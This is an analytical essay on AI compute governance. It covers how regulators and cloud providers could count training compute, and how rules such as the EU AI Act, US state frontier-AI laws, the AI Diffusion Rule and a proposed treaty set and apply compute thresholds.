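*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that it would be hard to stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last one. If the threshold is just above what the current generation used, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply clusters of that size. This argument holds for a tenfold jump but is much weaker for a run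 only a little over the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could split a run of 1.6×10^25 FLOP between two providers and keep both shares below it.

A provider can catch some split runs by tracking a customer's computing speed as well as its total compute. The 10,000 chips in the example finish their 0.8×10^25 FLOP in 23 days, and at that rate they would pass 10^25 within another week. A rule that covers any cluster fast enough for a reportable run would cover this customer even though it left early. Providers also meter data entering and leaving their networks, so they may notice a customer sending out a very large file just before closing its account. That would justify asking questions, though customers move large files for many other reasons.

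When a company buys compute through a reseller, the provider can still measure the machines' use, but it has to rely on the reseller to identify the company using them. If the reseller gives a false name, the compute estimate is still correct, but the regulator attributes it to the wrong company.

A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider, so it would be reporting on itself, though it could measure its compute better than anyone. Close partnerships between developers and cloud companies raise a similar problem, since both may profit from a run that the regulator doesn't know about. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

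### Matching the reports

Providers need a lower reporting threshold than developers, because a developer can split a training run between providers. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP for both, and a developer performs half of a 1.6×10^25 FLOP run at each of two providers, neither provider reports anything. Egan and Heim, whose KYC scheme Ansari summarises, propose that providers track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the regulatory threshold. With a trigger at half the threshold, each provider would report 0.8×10^25 FLOP, and the regulator could compare the sum with the developer's declaration.

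| Situation | Reported by A and B (10^25 FLOP) | Declared by the developer (10^25 FLOP) | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both providers report | 0.8 + 0.8 | 1.6 | The figures agree |
| B is abroad and files nothing; the developer declares everything | 0.8 + nothing | 1.6 | Half the declared compute has no provider record behind it |
| B is abroad and files nothing; the developer leaves it out | 0.8 + nothing | 0.8 | The figures agree, but half the compute is missing |
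| B is renting out A's chips, so both report the same work | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.8 | The developer appears to have hidden half its compute |

When both providers report, a match between their total and the developer's declaration is good evidence that the developer has declared its rented compute. But the match is imprecise if the providers assumed a utilisation of 40%, because the typical range of 30–50% would put the true total between 1.2 and 2.0×10^25. A developer that under-declared by a quarter would still be within that range. The regulator could narrow the range by asking for measured utilisation.

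The sum also doesn't show whether the developer trained one model or two smaller ones, each under the threshold. Rental dates help distinguish these cases. If a file large enough to hold the half-trained weights left A on the evening its rental ended, and the rental at B began the next day, the developer more likely trained one model.

When provider B is abroad and doesn't report, comparing declarations with provider reports puts an honest developer at a disadvantage. If the developer declares all 1.6×10^25 FLOP, the reports cover only half of it, and the regulator sends a letter about the gap. If it leaves out the foreign half, its declaration matches the reports and its total falls below the threshold. The regulator therefore can't treat a match as proof of compliance unless it can learn about foreign rentals another way, such as from the developer's accounts, which should show the payments.

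The double count in the last row is easier to fix. Providers would have to identify the cluster in each report and state whether the customer is a reseller, so that the regulator can count the compute once and attribute it to the company that used the chips.

### Getting reports from abroad

Governments could fill the foreign gap by accepting one another's reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes agreements under which an American provider would report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with Washington. This addresses the ally's objection to American companies reporting its firms to a foreign power. The example in the table would also require reporting in the other direction, with B's government collecting B's records and passing on the total.

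If only one country requires cloud providers to report, customers may move to providers elsewhere. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the customer checks in the US proposal but advised the Commerce Department to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had adopted complementary rules. The government would not get the information in those reports while it waited.

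Banking has a precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and presses countries to follow them. But while most governments want to stop organised crime, some may see lightly supervised data centres as a way to attract investment. Heim and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chipmakers and would work only as long as the United States and its partners control the best chips.

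Someone also has to check the providers. The American proposal would have let the department assess a provider's customer checks and request an audit, and it invited comments on whether to require regular audits. An auditor who can compare a provider's reports with its invoices and power use would find most of the clumsy omissions. To audit a provider abroad, the regulator needs the host government's cooperation or the provider's consent.

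### Privacy and trade secrets

The American proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to cover free trials and services that only pass on internet traffic, so a foreigner trying out a small web server would have had to prove their identity. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to users around the world who value the security of personal and commercial information. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but said the measures would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier draft had made the same point, arguing that skilled attackers know how to get past an identity check.

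Heim and colleagues reply that oversight of frontier training concerns a handful of large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people much more than companies. This is a reasonable defence of the training reports, but not of the wider identity checks, which Heim and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

Start dates, chip numbers and security incidents are company secrets that would interest any competitor. Technical readings can also be revealing. If a classifier can recognise a model's design from how the machines behave, a provider building a rival model could do the same. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the detailed data and alert the government only when they suspect a violation. This would protect customers better, but the regulator would lose the totals it needs for matching, because a provider that had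 recorded 0.8×10^25 FLOP would have no reason to suspect a violation.

Both governments and customers worry about reports that are sent across borders. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work if asked. Foreign customers may reasonably fear that a government would use a safety report to learn what its rivals are training.

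Confidential computing could in principle let a developer prove how much compute a training run used without revealing anything else. Many modern chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can run code without the provider seeing it and issue a signed statement about what ran. Researchers have done more work on auditing finished models than on training, and the method has not yet been properly tested in commercial data centres.

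### Meters built into the chips

A meter in the chip would work wherever the chip was, including in a developer's own data centre. Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale: "currently deployable" (a working system or prototype exists), "near-term" (only engineering work remains), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) and "speculative" (only a concept). Ansari rates monitoring in the chip as much less ready than monitoring elsewhere.

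| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Provider's billing and hardware records | Currently deployable |
| Classifying workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasive ones |
| KYC checks | Near-term |
| Monitoring power use | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |

KYC needs little new technology. Its rating reflects the difficulty of coordinating providers, since a customer refused by one can go to another.

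Engineers have proposed three designs for the on-chip meter. The cheapest adapts the performance counters that chips already have, but the chip's built-in software can read these counters, and they were not designed to resist tampering. The second spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down a permitted amount of use. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be exposed on its surface. The third uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but a single fault could disable the meter, and no one has published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari suggests using adapted counters first, where providers cooperate, and the sealed processor later, where more assurance is needed.

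None of these meters would identify the customer. A chip can report how many operations it performed, but the regulator still needs a rental contract or an ownership record to know whose they were. The meters would also take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work started in 2026, the chips would reach that point between 2031 and 2034.

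## Counting by model in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The EU AI Act's duties attach to a model and to the company that offers it in the EU, whether the developer trained it on its own machines in Ireland or on rented ones in Malaysia. The Act therefore works without anyone knowing who rented which chips. California, New York and Illinois also apply a compute threshold to each model, but they differ from the EU, and slightly from one another, in whom they cover.

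### Duties that follow the model

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The Act calls the developer of such a model its "provider", which here does not mean a cloud provider. Developers have duties "irrespective of whether they are established or located within the Union". Most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there.

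The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act and explains its interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines set the lower of two thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does only one job.

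The Act itself sets the higher threshold. It presumes that a model is among the most capable, and therefore poses a systemic risk, if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer that trained with 1×10^25 FLOP at home and 3×10^25 abroad used 4×10^25 in total, which is four times the threshold.

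A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. That standard rises as models improve, so the argument gets easier each year for a model trained with, say, 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Compute thus works mainly as a filter, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend.

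A developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once its model crosses the threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. Companies book chips well in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. A developer that decides on a 4×10^25 run on 1 March has until 15 March to send the notification, which may be months before the model exists. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain the method, but the guidelines don't require it to include the chips' location.

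At that stage the model isn't on the market, so the duty depends on the developer's intentions. The guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the EU market. A developer could say that it hasn't decided whether to release the model there, and the Commission would need to see its internal plans to prove otherwise.

### What goes into the total

The guidelines' general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the main training run), fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute for all 100. Developers do not have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download.

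The table applies these rules to an invented model with 160 billion weights.

| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 0.96 | Yes |
| Generating 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic text and keeping the best trillion | 0.10 | Yes, including the discarded text |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.04 | Yes |
| Experiments with training methods that the developer abandoned | 0.20 | No |
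| Training a separate model to score answers | 0.02 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.03 | No |

Pre-training alone puts the model just under the threshold, and the next two items bring the count to 1.10×10^25 FLOP. The developer used 1.35×10^25 FLOP in total, and a cloud provider's records would at best show that larger figure.

The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The developer then uses 0.2×10^25 FLOP to generate outputs from that model and 0.6×10^25 to train a smaller one on them. If it sells only the smaller model in Europe, it declares 0.8×10^25 FLOP, and the large run isn't counted for any model. This is similar to a steelmaker shipping only its cleaner steel to Europe, except that the distilled model inherits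 some of the larger one's abilities. The Commission could still designate the smaller model based on those abilities.

### Two estimates for one model

Developers may estimate their compute with either the hardware formula or the formula based on weights and tokens, which the guidelines call the architecture-based approach. They must count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The European Commission gives eight worked examples but uses only one method for each, so the examples don't show how much the two methods' estimates can differ.

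Suppose the developer of the 160-billion-weight model pre-trained it on 5,000 H100s for 50 days. The Commission gives the H100's peak speed as 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. The synthetic data and fine-tuning add 0.14×10^25 FLOP in every case.

| Method | Pre-training (10^25 FLOP) | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Must the developer notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: 6 × 160 billion × 10 trillion | 0.96 | 1.10 | Yes |
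| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 0.85 | 0.99 | No |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | 1.07 | 1.21 | Yes |

The architecture-based figure implies that the chips ran at about 45% of their peak. The developer can measure this utilization after the run, and under the guidelines it should keep tracking its compute during training. Before training, it has to forecast utilization, and a forecast of 40% would put its compute estimate just below the threshold.

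The guidelines would permit that forecast. A developer may choose any method as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. An estimate of 0.99×10^25 is therefore acceptable even if the real total is almost 1.3×10^25. A developer that had already fixed the size of its model and its data would find the lower figure harder to defend, because it could quickly do the other calculation and has to document its assumptions. The 4×10^25 model stays far above the threshold under either method.

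One of the Commission's examples suggests that the hardware method can greatly overestimate compute for small models. "Model H" has a billion weights and took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which the Commission estimates as 6.5×10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest training set in the other examples. Probably the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work.

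### Modifying another company's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original model carries systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the company must notify the Commission. Its paperwork only has to cover what it changed.

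A third of the 4×10^25 model's training compute is about 1.33×10^25 FLOP, so a company could add 1.2×10^25 FLOP of training without becoming responsible, although a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission uses a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and says it may change the rule.

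If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 0.33×10^25 for a systemic-risk model. By keeping its training compute secret, the original developer can make its customers responsible at a quarter of the compute that would otherwise apply. This gives customers a reason to ask for the figure, which is one of the few pressures towards disclosure that don't come from the regulator.

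### What market counting catches

The Act counts training compute by model, so the total stays the same if an independent company signs the lease or the run is split among several cloud providers or countries. Having another company do the training doesn't shift responsibility either, because a company that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is responsible for it.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid the Act is not to offer its model in the EU. But suppose an American developer supplies its model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission would treat the American developer as having placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer had clearly ruled out distribution and use there. In that case, the Brazilian company would become responsible for the model, even though it did not train the model and may not know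 how much compute was used to train it.

The rules are less clear for models used internally. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens European job applicants would count. A developer that uses a model only for its own research can argue that the model isn't on the market, although it may be more capable than anything the company sells.

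The Act also relies on developers to declare their compute. Failing to notify is a breach, and the Commission can designate the model and fine the company, but officials first have to suspect the breach. If the model's weights are public, officials can count them and need only the amount of training data to estimate the compute. For a closed model, they may know neither the number of weights nor the amount of data. Reports from cloud providers would give them a second figure to compare with the developer's, but the Act doesn't require such reports.

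### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require information from developers, evaluate their models, and request measures such as withdrawing a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For compute accounting, the power to require information matters most, because officials can ask for the chip-hours, measured utilisation and training-data size used to estimate a model's training compute.

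The Commission expected the first notifications by 16 August 2025, about a year before it could enforce the requirement. They were to cover every model above the threshold that companies had trained, were training or planned to train for release in the EU after the rules began. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the rules began into compliance.

According to the guidelines, the Commission's AI Office, which is in charge, intends to start with informal cooperation during training and move to formal proceedings later. Companies that sign an approved code of practice can expect the office to check mainly whether they follow it. Those that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This approach is sensible for a small office, but it means the office will mostly scrutinize companies that have already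 come forward.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, so the 4×10^25 model falls outside all of them. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports a handful of models above the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

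California enacted its law in September 2025, and the text is available in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which it later amended to match California's law more closely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), that law takes effect in January 2027, with some duties starting a year later.

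| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Whoever has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Same | Nearly the same |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
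| Geographical reach | No clause on the location of the chips | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state | Developers whose models people in the state can use, according to Crowell & Moring |
| Notable addition | Yearly review of the definitions | Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

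These definitions depend on training a model, whereas the EU's depend on offering one. A company that trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and never releases it is still a frontier developer under California's definition. If the company is also large, it must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of the model, so California's law covers some internal use that the EU's may miss. It is doubtful that the state could enforce this against a foreign company with no business or users in California.

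Of the three laws, only New York's is worded so that the chips' location could clearly matter. A model trained partly in a data centre in Buffalo is arguably "developed" in part in the state, even if nobody there can use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as covering developers that make their models available in New York. On either reading, location can affect only whether the law applies, and the developer still counts all its training towards the 10^26 threshold. A cloud provider that only hosts someone else's model has no duties as a frontier developer.

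Both the California and New York laws cover a company that "initiated" the training, which should include one that pays another company to do it. New York's law goes further by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so a developer and a company that signs a lease on its behalf could count as a single person.

The state laws are less clear about modified models. In both states the total includes the original training run and any further training a developer applies to an existing model, with no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Suppose a company adds 0.2×10^26 operations to another company's model of 0.9×10^26. The total is now above the threshold, but the second company did less than a fifth of the training. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the second company is exempt, but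 the rule for adding up the total suggests that it is covered.

California and New York also don't require developers to report the compute figure. The transparency reports they require must list details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Each developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26, so a company that reports nothing may be below the threshold or may be breaking the law. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Illinois's auditors will examine risks and safeguards and could usefully check the compute figure too, but they will audit only companies that accept that the law covers them.

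### Regulating the company

The $500 million revenue test moves the American laws partway towards regulating companies instead of models. Ordinary frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework. In California and New York, only large developers face civil penalties for breaching these duties, and the maximum penalty starts at $1 million. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

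In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, identified by something like annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that the compute used to train a single model is becoming a worse guide to what it can do, as developers get more out of inference and other techniques. They also argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how it protects its weights and what it does with models it hasn't released. A spending test would also spare small companies that train or modify one large model.

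This would close several of the gaps in market counting. The developer that distils a small model from a large unreleased one would be covered because of its budget, regardless of what it sold in Europe. Spending on chips rented abroad would also count, because the bills appear in the group's accounts, which auditors already check.

The counterargument is that danger doesn't always come from big spenders. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Under the law's revenue test, a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but earns $40 million a year could train a model above 10^26 operations without needing a safety framework. A spending test works better in this case, but it would still miss a company that copied a frontier model's abilities cheaply. A developer could also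 split the work with an independent partner so that both stay below the spending threshold.

A law that applied to companies with either a very large model or a very large budget would cover more than the American approach, which requires both for the main duties. It would also bring in more small companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. For a law that requires safety plans and incident reports, I expect the extra cost would be modest if the compute threshold stayed high.

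A budget test cannot replace a compute count where the law limits the amount of training, because the price of compute varies. A billion dollars buys 500 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, but only 250 million at $4.

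## Fixed allowances in the AI Diffusion Rule and a proposed treaty

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set fixed allowances for countries and companies. The bureau argued in the official notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that the most capable models could help people build weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also wanted trusted buyers abroad to benefit from AI.

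### Three groups of countries

The favoured group was the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries could import chips for use there without applying for individual licences. The bureau would normally refuse applications from Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rest, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), could buy chips up to a limit.

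A buyer's group depended on where its parent company was located as well as where the chips were. A Chinese company that wanted chips for a data centre in Norway would therefore face the same presumption of refusal as it would for a data centre in Shanghai, even if it set up a Norwegian subsidiary.

### Converting the limits into chips

The AI Diffusion Rule gives each country in the middle group 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, according to the text archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,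 2025), the draft treaty discussed below, uses the same figure. Chips tend to work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the choice of number format makes little difference to TPP.

Dividing 790 million by 15,824 gives about 49,900 H100s. The table converts the rule's other limits in the same way.

| Limit | Million TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exemption, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
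| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| National company allocation in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The country allocation, like any limit on the stock of chips, did not cap the size of a model. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could perform the 4×10^25 FLOP of the earlier example in about 23 days.

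A country could also hold more chips than its allocation. A company that passed the bureau's security and ownership checks could become a "national validated end user" and receive its own allocation in each country where it had this status. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips under that allocation would no longer count against the host country's total. In 2027, a single validated company could therefore have held more than six times its host country's allocation.

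Shipments under the low-volume exemption also didn't count towards a country's total, because the bureau counted only licensed chips and exempt shipments needed no licence. The limit of 1,700 H100s a year applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company couldn't multiply it by creating subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated companies in one country could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's three-year allocation. The bureau would have known about some of these imports in advance, because exporters had to notify it before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

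### Tying foreign capacity to capacity at home

Large cloud companies from the favoured group could apply for a different status, "universal validated end user", which let them equip data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a fixed chip allowance for each country. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. The bureau would calculate these shares from the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide.

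Suppose an American cloud company owns the equivalent of a million H100s, with 600,000 in the United States, 200,000 in allied countries and 200,000 in the middle group, including 60,000 in Malaysia. It wants to move 50,000 from Ohio to Malaysia, where power is cheaper. That would put 110,000 chips, or 11% of its total, in Malaysia, which is more than the rule allows. It could instead spread the 50,000 over several middle-group countries where it has little capacity. But this would bring its share in the middle group to exactly 25%, and it would then need three more chips in the United States or allied countries for every chip it added in the middle group.

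This is a fairly direct defence against leakage. A limit on chips inside the United States alone would have encouraged the company to build in Malaysia. The ratios discouraged this, since every chip the company moved out of the favoured countries raised the foreign share without raising the total. Because the rule counted the whole corporate group, the company also couldn't improve its ratio by giving the Malaysian chips to a subsidiary.

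The company could instead have sold the chips to an independent Malaysian firm and rented them back. The ratios covered chips that the company owned, so the sale would have removed them from its count. The Malaysian firm would then have needed room in the country's allocation or an allocation of its own. Changing the contracts would thus have moved the chips from one limit to another, although the second limit left a lot of room, at up to 320,000 H100s per validated company.

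The ratios did not limit total compute, because a company that doubled its American capacity could double its foreign capacity too. They also did not restrict what each site was used for, so a company could in principle have run chatbots at home and trained its largest models abroad. The bureau dealt with that possibility separately.

### Rented chips and models trained abroad

The rule introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced models that developers had not released publicly. The controls covered a model only if training it took more operations than matching the best published model would. If matching that published model took 2×10^26 operations, for example, the controls would not apply to models trained with fewer. The threshold would therefore rise as published models improved.

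Validated companies needed permission to train a controlled model, "in whole or in part", outside the favoured group, so without it they couldn't do the first half of a run in Texas and the second in Malaysia. The same condition barred validated companies from renting out chips to train such a model if the customer's headquarters were outside the favoured group, even when the chips were inside it. This restriction was close to purchaser counting. A Swedish company importing chips under the exemption for allies had to promise much the same, but its supplier had to send the bureau that promise only once the buyer's chips totalled 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

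Providers in the United States had a milder duty. When one helped a foreign customer train a controlled model, the bureau advised it to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A Brazilian developer could have trained a model in Virginia and then been unable to take it home, because the bureau would normally refuse to license weights for companies from outside the favoured group.

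Training outside the United States didn't avoid the weights control either. The bureau claimed authority over controlled weights produced in any foreign data centre equipped with the relevant chips, even if no American company took part. But it exempted weights that a developer intentionally published, which anyone in an embargoed country can download.

The rule let foreign customers rent chips for inference and fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations originally used to train it. A provider would have had to distinguish these uses from forbidden training.

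### Objections to a fixed cap

As frontier training runs grow, a cap fixed in TPP supports fewer of them. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), whom Scher and colleagues cite, estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, a country whose allocation could support one frontier run a year in early 2025 could support only a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of a run a year in early 2027. Faster chips wouldn't help, because a chip with twice the TPP uses up twice as much of the allocation.

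However, the cap becomes looser when measured by what the chips can produce. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 50,000 H100s could do after two years what 450,000 could have done at the start. TPP also ignores memory, so an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but faster memory, used up no more of the allocation. The cap therefore grew stricter each year as a way to keep other countries behind the leaders, but weaker as a way to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

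The bureau planned to review the allocations every year with three other departments. It set figures only through 2027, arguing that three years of fixed figures would make planning easier for industry. Company allocations rose eightfold over that period. A country could raise its allocation by up to 100% if it gave the US government assurances.

The rule's burden on friendly countries is harder to defend. The favoured group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal. Poland would not necessarily have run short of compute, because an American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them there without using any of Poland's allocation. But Polish companies that wanted to own chips would have had to share that allocation of 50,000, pass the bureau's checks or stay within the low-volume exemption. The rule thus pushed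 them towards renting from American providers, which also kept their compute within reach of American law.

Buyers who can't get enough American chips may turn to Chinese ones. To discourage this, the bureau required companies seeking validated status to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from embargoed countries. This works as long as American chips are much better or easier to get than the alternatives. It doesn't affect companies that don't want validated status, and the bureau loses influence over each company that switches permanently to a Chinese supplier.

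Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the bureau announced that its officials would not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The bureau promised to publish a formal repeal and to issue a replacement later. No country reached its allocation under an enforced rule, so there is no evidence of how far buyers would have reorganised their contracts or moved to other suppliers.

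### The volume limit on sales to China

In January 2026, a rule that loosened the controls on China brought back a quantity limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, provided they have a TPP below 21,000, meet a limit on memory speed, and were already on sale in the United States.

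To qualify, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, the limit for China and Macau is 300,000 across all licences. The rule's introduction describes the limit in terms of product shipped, while the legal text uses TPP, but the two are equivalent when every unit has the same TPP.

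Like the Diffusion Rule's ratios, this limit rises with domestic supply. But it applies to each chip model separately and doesn't cover faster chips that American customers can buy and Chinese customers can't, so the gap in total capacity can be much wider than two to one. The limit also doesn't count Chinese-made chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Renting could raise the limit on chip exports to China. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H200s in an American data centre. The provider bought and uses them in the United States, so they arguably count as American shipments, which would allow the exporter to send 5,000 more to China. Under a limit based on where chips are located, compute used by a Chinese company therefore counts as part of America's lead.

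Under the rule, a buyer of chips shipped to China must have KYC procedures that keep out remote users such as military and intelligence bodies, and the exporter must describe those procedures in its application. The exporter must also list any intended rental customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, it and its customers need the bureau's approval to share weights trained on them with users not listed in the application. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims.

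These checks identify users but do not limit how much compute each may use. A Chinese company on the list could rent the whole cluster for one training run. The bureau would also struggle to check a customer list inside a Chinese data centre, and if the list were false, it could respond mainly by refusing further licences. Chinese companies that want to buy chips for their data centres in other countries still face a presumption of refusal.

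### FLOP limits in the draft treaty

These American limits all apply to chips, whereas the draft treaty of November 2025 would limit training itself in every country that joins. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they propose a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent its development until researchers know how to make it safe.

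| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors from both the United States and China must approve on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model made before the treaty | Prohibited |

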